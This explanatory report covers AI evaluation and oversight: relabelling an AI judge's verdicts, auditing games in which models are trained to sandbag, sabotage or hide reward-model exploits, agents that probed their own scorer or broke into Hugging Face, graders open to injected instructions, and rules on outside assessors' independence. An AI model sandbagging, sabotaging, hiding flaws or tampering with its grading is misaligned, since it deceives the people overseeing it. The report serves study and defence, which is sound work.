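In blind human relabelling, people give the final verdict instead of the evaluator. Someone outside the training team draws a random sample of answers that the evaluator passed and removes any sign of which version of the chatbot wrote them. They also mix in some flagged answers so the labellers cannot guess the evaluator's verdicts. Two people can label each answer separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

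In the 2.8% case, the weak assessor flagged 28 answers and passed 972. Of those it passed, 180 were harmful, or 18.5%. The chance that a random sample of 20 passes contains at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 0.185)^20 ≈ 98%

If the chatbot had really improved and the assessor still had a sensitivity of 0.9, only about two of the 972 passed answers would be harmful. A sample of 20 would have about a 4% chance of containing one. Relabelling 20 answers can therefore distinguish the two cases quite reliably.

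Finding rarer harms takes much larger samples. The table shows how many passed answers people would have to label for a 95% chance of including at least one harmful answer. It assumes that the labellers recognise every harmful answer but wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones.

| Share of passed answers that are harmful | Answers to label | Harmful answers expected | Harmless answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
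| 18.5% | 15 | about 3 | less than 1 |
| 1% | 299 | about 3 | about 3 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 3 | about 30 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 3 | about 300 |

In the last row, the labellers would wrongly flag about 100 harmless answers for every harmful one they found. Experts could review the flagged answers to remove the false alarms, but they would not see the harmful answers that the labellers had missed. For example, labellers without medical training might overlook the same errors in dangerous medical advice that the evaluator does.

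### Correcting the reported rate

Relabelling also provides up-to-date values of the assessor's sensitivity, s, and false-alarm rate, f, for the correction formula q = (R − f)/(s − f).

In the 2.8% case, suppose the developers use the sensitivity of 0.9 that they measured before training:

q = (0.028 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) ≈ 2%

If they measure it again and find that it has fallen to 0.1, they get a very different result:

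q = (0.028 − 0.01)/(0.1 − 0.01) = 20%

The second figure is the true rate, and the first is only a tenth of it. The first is also more misleading than an uncorrected figure, because readers will think someone has corrected for the assessor's errors. The correction works only if people outside the loop measure s and f on current answers.

They could do this by relabelling all 28 flagged answers and 400 of the passed ones. They would expect to find about 20 harmful answers in the first group and 74 in the second. These results would put the true rate between roughly 16% and 24%, and the sensitivity between about 0.08 and 0.12. Lee and colleagues propose allocating the labelling adaptively, which reduces the uncertainty.

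The formula also assumes that s is greater than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the two are equal, the assessor flags harmful and harmless answers equally often, so its flags can't be used to tell them apart, and the formula divides by zero. The standard estimate of the uncertainty also assumes that the labelled answers are independent of the ones under test, according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

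The formula also doesn't help when an assessor flags nothing, because if R and f are both zero, q is zero for any positive sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* describes this problem and also notes that it measured the share of known kinds of failure its monitor caught, while the correction needs the share of individual failures caught. These shares can differ greatly if some kinds of failure are much more common than others.

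*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how much the correction can depend on a small labelled sample. It used a language model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. People labelled 164 pairs, and the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. With only 70 similar pairs, the model's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.95.

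The study then applied these error rates to 65,704 pairs, including some that compared two human reviewers, although the labelled sample had no such pairs. The study calls the assumption that the error rates carry over plausible but untested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns about the same assumption when researchers reuse one set of labels for several models. The assumption is particularly doubtful in closed-loop training because the chatbot's answers change from round to round.

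### Planting flaws for others to find

Relabelling depends on people recognising failures. A blind auditing game tests an assessor's ability to find flaws. One team plants a flaw and another looks for it, so the organisers know the right answer in advance.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with a model they had trained to exploit mistakes in reward models and hide that it did so. Some of these mistakes led reward models to favour answers with needless film recommendations. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered what it was doing (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

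A method that exposes a flaw in one model may not expose it in another. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same flaw in a Llama model. Asking the original model to write the user's next message had exposed the flaw in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a text about a strangely behaving assistant had exposed it in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the replica.

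The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately performed below their true ability in a test. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of these odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The blue team, which played the assessor, did not know which models were which.

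A referee enforced the rules and judged the blue team against the organisers' stated criteria. To win, the blue team had to assign each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model at most 50%, and support its accusations with understandable evidence. After 160 hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly. It was confident that only one of the models should be deployed, and that model was a sandbagger.

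The blue team then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and got two of the five right. One of those two correct answers was marginal. The team gave a benign model a 49% chance of sandbagging, which counted as correct, but it gave the same estimate to a model that was sandbagging.

Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability of both sandbagging models. But it also improved some of the benign models, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

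Taylor and colleagues also tested holding out part of the assessment by preventing the red team from training its models against detectors that read a model's internal activity. These detectors correctly raised suspicion about one sandbagger, but the planted habits also caused false alarms. Keeping them out of training helped the blue team less than it might have, because the red team could still guess what would interfere with the detectors.

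Anthropic had more success in a game with easier targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who usually performs such audits at Anthropic reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

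The agent's reports and average scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but left that evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. An evaluator's overall figure can therefore look reassuring even when its records contain proof of a serious flaw. Reading the most suspicious records separately takes a few hours and can reveal the flaw.

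Anthropic employed both the people who planted the flaws and the person who searched for them. The game separated their roles by limiting what the searcher knew. This was enough to test his method, but not to show whether he would report a real problem that threatened a product launch.

Games with human players are hard to repeat because the players remember the answers. The AuditBench study by Sheshadri and colleagues uses an automated investigator instead. The study covered 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and the investigator searched each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per search, and another model counted the search as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of searches using ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best additional tool.

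The investigator's success depended heavily on how the flaw had been planted. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of searches on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. An assessor that had practised only on the easiest group would overestimate its ability to find flaws.

Hints can have the same effect. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, a blue team that used adversarial attacks always identified which of two small image classifiers was compromised, but it had received hints about the harmful behaviour.

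Auditors can also check safety research itself for flaws, which matters if AI systems carry out that research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had one researcher complete ten projects honestly and then produce 12 sabotaged versions. A neutral "gray team" chose the research questions and judged the results. The 25 auditors had full records, AI assistance and 90 minutes for each of their 104 audits.

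The auditors were more suspicious of a sabotaged project than of an honest one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have. The best AI model found 32%, but the sample was too small to show that it was better than the humans.

Different auditors often found different flaws. With half credit for partly identified flaws, the average score rose from 21.9% for one human audit to 33.9% for the best results of two. This supports hiring a second auditor, but the calculation assumes that someone can tell which of the auditors' suggestions are correct.

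False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the game, where most projects are presumably free of sabotage. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of those flagged by auditors at this level of skill would really be sabotaged, so an organisation would have to investigate about 60 flagged projects to find one saboteur.

Planted flaws are also imperfect substitutes for natural ones. A flaw trained into a model on purpose might leave unusually clear traces, making it easier to find than one that arose by accident. But a red team can make a flaw harder to find by training the model to hide it. An assessor's success rate in a game is therefore only a rough estimate of how often it would detect real failures.

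### Keeping the grader out of reach

None of these controls helps if the tested system can interfere with its own grading. This is a particular danger with AI agents, which can run programs and open files. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents during an evaluation and found that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how their scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

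Engineers can separate the grader from the agent by running the grader on another machine, under an account the agent cannot use. The agent should have no access to the grader's code, the answer key or the stored results. A separate program should record the agent's actions, so the grader does not have to rely on the agent's own report. The grader should start only after the agent has finished.

Isolating the grader on a separate machine takes extra engineering and makes tests slower and harder to repair. A developer who could once correct a broken task in minutes may now need permission to enter the grader's machine. Isolation can also fail if both machines share a password or a forgotten internet connection.

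Even a well-isolated grader has to read what the agent produces. If the grader is a language model, an answer could contain a hidden instruction to award full marks. Where possible, engineers can instead use a simple program to check a fact, such as whether the agent changed a particular file. When grading requires judgement, they can plant similar instructions in a few answers and see whether the grader follows them.

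## Institutional controls on AI developers and their evaluators

An assessor who uses a frozen grading model and a hidden test may still depend on the developer for work, payment, data and permission to publish. Engineers cannot remove this dependence, but contracts and laws can reduce it.

Outside assessors, usually called evaluators in the AI industry, have mostly tested models remotely by sending them requests. In an embedded assessment, they typically work in the developer's offices, with access similar to an employee's to its systems, staff and documents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR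 and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded assessments whether or not its rivals followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would also give outside assessors employee-like access. The value of these promises depends on who appoints the assessors, who pays them, what they can see, what they can publish, and who hears about their most serious findings.

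### Who chooses the assessor?

Developers currently choose their own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

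Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have chosen lenient assessors. METR had already criticised Anthropic in public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls OpenAI's partners credible, although he thinks OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. But a developer that chooses its own assessors can switch to more lenient ones later.

Suppose five assessors each have a 20% chance of approving an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. If an outside body assigns one of them at random, the model has a 20% chance of approval. If the developer can ask all five in private and publish only the most favorable report, the developer has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval.

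*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

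Charnock and colleagues and Kalkar and colleagues summarise the main laws and pledges on outside assessment. Most still let the developer choose.

| Measure | Must developers have an outside assessment? | What it requires on independence | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Yes, if they have signed the code | Evaluators must be external, independent and "adequately qualified" | The developer arranges the evaluation |
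| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large developers of the most advanced models | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of such developers | The developer hires the auditor |
| California SB 813 | No | Organisations that want state approval must demonstrate independence, expertise and documented methods | The state approves organisations, but does not assign them |
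| White House accord, September 2026 | No, the pledge is voluntary | Companies promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators | The company |

California controls who may call themselves an approved assessor but does not require developers to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The public will then know who audits AI systems, but registration does not make those auditors independent.

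Connecticut can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems, and a company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for the most lenient assessor. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce.

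Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of assessor away from developers. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would assign each assessment by rotation or competitive bidding. The developer could object to an assessor with a documented conflict of interest or insufficient qualifications, but could not ask for a different one merely because it expected a better result. This goes further than even the European bank tests, in which banks hire their own testers.

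*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the more modest proposal that all audits use standard terms of engagement, so that developers cannot look for an auditor who will accept a weaker contract. Developers could adopt these terms without waiting for a law, but they could still choose an auditor known for leniency.

### Who pays?

Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside assessments usually happen because a developer either agrees to let assessors in or commissions and pays for the work. They cite Anthropic's partnership with Accenture as an example of paid work.

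More than 100 researchers and others have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks that developers not own or govern the organisations that assess them, do other significant business with those organisations, or pay them according to their findings. Whether Accenture meets the condition on other business depends on what else it sells to or buys from Anthropic.

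These conditions would prevent a bonus for a clean report but would still allow the developer to pay a flat fee, so an assessor could be lenient to keep the client.

Illinois's requirement that auditors be financially independent raises a similar difficulty. If the developer hires and pays the auditor, the requirement must allow that payment and probably rules out only other ties, such as owning shares in the company. The law will protect the public less if it is that narrow.

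Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a compulsory pool. An administrator independent of developers and assessors would select the assessors and pay them as they completed agreed stages of the work. Assessors would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since paying for failures would give them a reason to raise false alarms. Part of the pool would be a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto its use.

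The proposal borrows from several existing arrangements. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the agency decides whether to approve them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm and make the firm pay for it, although sometimes the firm appoints the reviewer. Meta uses a trust to fund the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust started with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board relies on the company for further payments, so a trust only delays financial dependence.

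The best direct evidence for changing who chooses and pays assessors comes from the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. That experiment also used surprise checks, and a pool for AI assessors would probably need an equivalent. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an oversight body re-examine some assessments at random, along with those that have especially serious consequences or attract credible complaints.

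A pool could also be slow. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading laboratories. If collecting bids and appointing an assessor took eight weeks, the developer might replace the model before anyone tested it. The administrator could avoid this by assigning an assessor to a developer for several years.

### What can assessors see?

METR's early assessments were short. At OpenAI, two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood initially had only two days on site, though OpenAI later invited them back twice. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Outsiders therefore led the investigation,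 but automated assessors of a kind whose errors are hard to spot did much of the analysis.

Anthropic gave METR much broader access in October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged information, and they do not automatically see details of the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because its assessors may also work for other companies.

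OpenAI's four arrangements, which began in November, are more varied. The details in the table come from Mother Jones, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the assessors' own accounts, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
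|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed for assessing alignment |
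| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

This is still a large increase in effort. If all three investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked on each of their six days at OpenAI, their investigation took 18 person-days. Six people working for four months would put in about 500.

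OpenAI's embedded assessors have less access than its employees do. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for judging safety claims.

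Both sides may be right, because narrow access is often enough to answer a narrow question. Transluce does not need to read every internal OpenAI message to find out whether a particular test detects deception. The limits on access matter more if OpenAI or its customers treat four narrow assessments as a judgment of the company's overall safety.

Charnock and colleagues want outside assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They also want developers to provide anything more that assessors ask for, or give a specific reason for refusing. But assessors with the same access as a developer's own risk team may not see information that managers keep from that team.

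Kalkar and colleagues would instead start from what the assessor needs to know. The assessor would write a plan listing the evidence required, and an oversight body would check that the requests were proportionate. An arbitration authority would settle disputes and could order the developer to comply. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from large online platforms. The researchers must show that their requests are necessary and proportionate, and a platform can propose alternatives.

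They also want assessors to be able to report insufficient evidence. Suppose a developer refuses an assessor access to three of ten safeguards, and the other seven work. A report that seven out of seven passed would look perfect, although as few as 70% of the safeguards might work. If the assessor also reported that three were unchecked, the developer would not benefit from refusing access.

AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum requirements for individual assessments. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026), assessors should at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally be able to examine its internal workings. They should also have enough time and computing power, and control over their scope, their methods and how they present the results.

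Access also determines how confident an assessor can be. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. So for now, outside auditors must trust some of what the developer provides.

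### Can employees talk to assessors?

Employees can tell assessors which safeguards are weak and which documents to ask for. Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for information in excluded categories. At OpenAI, Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

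This could discourage an employee who wants to report a manager's decision, because the company would learn about the conversation in advance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they have learned informally.

A dispute at OpenAI made these rules more important. The company confirmed on October 1 that it had dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside assessor, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, worked on safety and alignment, and two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

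The former employees say OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

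OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found clear violations of policy and a significant breach of trust beyond what the employees had described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said many of the company's researchers worked productively with outside organisations (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

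Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Balesni worried that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors the following month. That is evidence against OpenAI wanting to drop METR, but it does not show whether the dismissals were fair.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly to assessors, even if OpenAI's account is true. Employees who do not know what their dismissed colleagues shared, or which rule it broke, are safest telling assessors very little. A written list of forbidden subjects, like Anthropic's, gives employees more certainty than a list of approved people because they can check what they plan to say against it.

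### Who decides what the public learns?

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Other assessors have less freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of assessors, with METR alone at the top. Organisations in the middle tier can publish without permission, but those in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval.

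A developer that can block reports can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose assessors complete ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and the developer blocks three of those four. The public would see seven reports, only one of them unfavourable, so the unfavourable share would appear to be 14% instead of 40%. If the developer had to disclose that each review took place, readers would at least know that three were missing.

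There is some evidence that METR uses its freedom to criticise AI developers publicly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case that one category of risk was very low. METR published this criticism even though it had relied partly on confidential material from Anthropic.

Apollo Research has secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work with OpenAI. This lets readers judge how much OpenAI's restrictions affected the result, although it does not give Apollo the right to publish every finding.

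Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer would see a draft and could remove sensitive information under a narrow rule, but the assessor would keep editorial control and state whether the removals affected the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the developer and an oversight body, and publish a shorter statement of the scope, result and limitations. This protects more secrets, but the public would have to trust the oversight body to notice if the short statement was too favorable.

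### Who hears about serious findings?

Suppose an assessor finds that a developer's monitoring system misses much of what its AI agents do, and the developer's managers refuse to delay a product to fix it. Publishing the finding immediately could help attackers, but reporting it privately to the same managers would probably achieve nothing.

Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to the assessor's findings. If a serious problem remained unresolved, the assessor would take it to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As embedded assessments matured, the assessor could also go to a government body if those bodies failed to resolve the problem. The developer would publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepted and report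 on its progress.

Everyone in this process except the government body is part of the developer's own governance system. In European bank tests, by contrast, a public authority routinely receives the testers' report. Kalkar and colleagues propose a system closer to the European one, in which an oversight body would always receive the full findings. The relevant regulator or court would also receive them if the developer had to correct something.

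They also insist that the assessor only report how the system performed and leave a regulator, court or customer to decide what to do about it. This would relieve the assessor of pressure over the commercial consequences, since it would not decide whether to stop a release.

Anthropic has proposed a much higher threshold for government action in a draft bill it sent to Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an assessment found an imminent catastrophic risk from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This threshold would prevent constant intervention, but the monitoring failure described above would probably not meet it, because a gap in monitoring makes harm more likely without making any particular disaster imminent.

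### When assessors have something to gain or lose

Owning shares in the developer creates a conflict of interest, so AEF-1 tells assessors to step aside if they or an immediate family member directly own part of the company. This rule excludes some of the best-informed people, because former employees of AI companies may know where to look for weaknesses and still own shares from their old jobs.

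The rule also covers only the company being assessed. An assessor with shares in a rival could gain from an unfairly harsh report, a risk that Wackenhut's mock attackers also posed. Disclosing all significant investments in the industry would address both cases, and Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory.

Assessors may also hope to work for the developer later, which could make them reluctant to write an unfavourable report even if nobody at the company ever mentioned a job. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods so that assessors cannot immediately join a company they have audited and former employees cannot immediately audit the company they left. OpenAI's assessment protocols include such periods.

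The right length for the ban is hard to set. A one-year ban would last almost nine times as long as Transluce's six-week pilot and might lead some experts to refuse the work, but a ban of a few weeks would not change anyone's plans. Its length could reasonably depend on how much influence a person had, with a longer ban for whoever signed the final report.

An assessor that advises a developer on repairs and later checks whether they worked faces a self-review threat, because it is partly judging its own advice. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid assessors to sell such advice to companies they assess, much as US law bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Assessors could still describe a problem and specify what evidence would show that it was fixed, but the developer would have to design the repair itself.

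The roles of adviser and assessor can overlap even when nobody is selling a service. In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of an early and a revised version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) did the same for the automated research section of another Anthropic report. If Anthropic made its revisions in response to METR's comments, METR was partly judging its own advice in the second reviews.

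METR handled this by publishing both reviews each time and directing readers to its review of the original version, so they can see what METR thought before any revisions. In the May case, the updated review was still unfavourable, so METR evidently did not approve the section just because Anthropic had changed it. A different assessor who had not commented on the original could provide a further check by reviewing the revised version.

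Goodfire will use its tools to help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, which makes it partly a defender. Its findings may be valuable, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to judge whether a model it had helped to correct was safe to release.

Dependence on one client may be the hardest conflict to avoid, since only a few companies build the most advanced models. Suppose an assessor earns $10 million a year, and an unfavourable report makes a client 30 percentage points more likely to leave. If one developer provides all the income, the report costs the assessor an expected $3 million. If five developers each provide a fifth, the expected cost is $600,000. Having more clients would help less if all five avoided assessors with a reputation for strictness. A pooled fund would help more than extra clients, because no single developer could end the assessor's income.

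An assessor who accepts no payment may still need the developer's models, data and computers to do any work. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African projects on AI evaluation and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. When evaluators designed a project but did not control the resources it needed, they were never more than partly independent. The projects mostly concerned local languages and uses, not secret models at large companies, but the same reasoning applies to METR, because Anthropic and OpenAI give it access voluntarily.

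METR keeps its embedded team at Anthropic apart from colleagues who work with the company on other projects, and those colleagues cannot see the team's work. This separation protects confidential information but does less to protect the team's independence, because METR as a whole would lose something if Anthropic withdrew its cooperation.

### Are there enough qualified assessors?

Each rule against conflicts of interest excludes some candidates. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified people is already small and overlaps heavily with the staff of leading developers and the evaluators they hire. Illinois will need auditors from 2028. Regulators of bank tests have already faced complaints that strict requirements leave too few testers.

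Small teams may also be overwhelmed. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the flow of documents. He seems right that six people cannot audit the whole company, but they could still examine a few safeguards thoroughly if their report made clear what they had left out.

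Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors form consortia or subcontract work when one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. Kalkar and colleagues would approve each organisation only for particular kinds of work, so an expert on AI tutors could not automatically assess cyberattacks. They also want to slip test cases with known answers into assessors' ordinary work without telling them which ones they are. This would help reveal which assessors lack skill, because it would measure their performance when they are not trying to impress an examiner.

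When skills are scarce, a temporary exception to role separation could be reasonable if the assessor disclosed the conflict and someone else reviewed the work. Making the exception permanent would remove the incentive to train more people.

### Does access put secrets at risk?

Developers have good reasons to worry about assessors working in their offices, who may accidentally see unreleased models or security weaknesses and could later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that embedded assessments may pose a greater risk to intellectual property than remote ones. They suggest vetting assessors, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take out of the building. For the most sensitive systems, on-site work could be safer than remote access because the developer would not have to send the material anywhere.

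Legal risk is harder to manage. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control over its systems. A company facing such a suit may fear that an assessor's notes will become evidence against it. Clear rules on legally compelled disclosure would reduce the uncertainty, but a contract between a developer and its assessor cannot prevent a court from requesting the notes.

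This is more a reason to make assessment compulsory than to oppose it. If the scheme is voluntary, the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stay out, and those who take part take on risks that their competitors avoid.

### Could the assessors become too close to the developers?

An assessor who works beside a developer's staff for months may come to share their assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing existing social ties and similar schools of thought among assessors and employees of leading AI companies, and warn that the field could develop a "monoculture". People who agree on which dangers matter might overlook the same problems, much as similar language models do.

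Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a public authority and a bank cannot tell them to leave, whereas METR is a private organisation that works at Anthropic because the company invited it.

Several assessors with different backgrounds could reduce this danger, especially if they published their disagreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain business if audits became more common, so their support for more audits is less persuasive than their support for a body with power over their employers.

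An overseer can weaken too, as the PCAOB's smaller budget and proposed rule changes in 2026 suggest. The fund administrator could add a cheaper check that would not depend entirely on the overseer's strictness. It could use the protected reserve to pay a second assessor to repeat a random sample of each first assessor's tests, and publish how often the two disagreed. The second assessor would need the same access as the first, so either the developer would have to agree to this before the first assessment began, or the law would have to require it.
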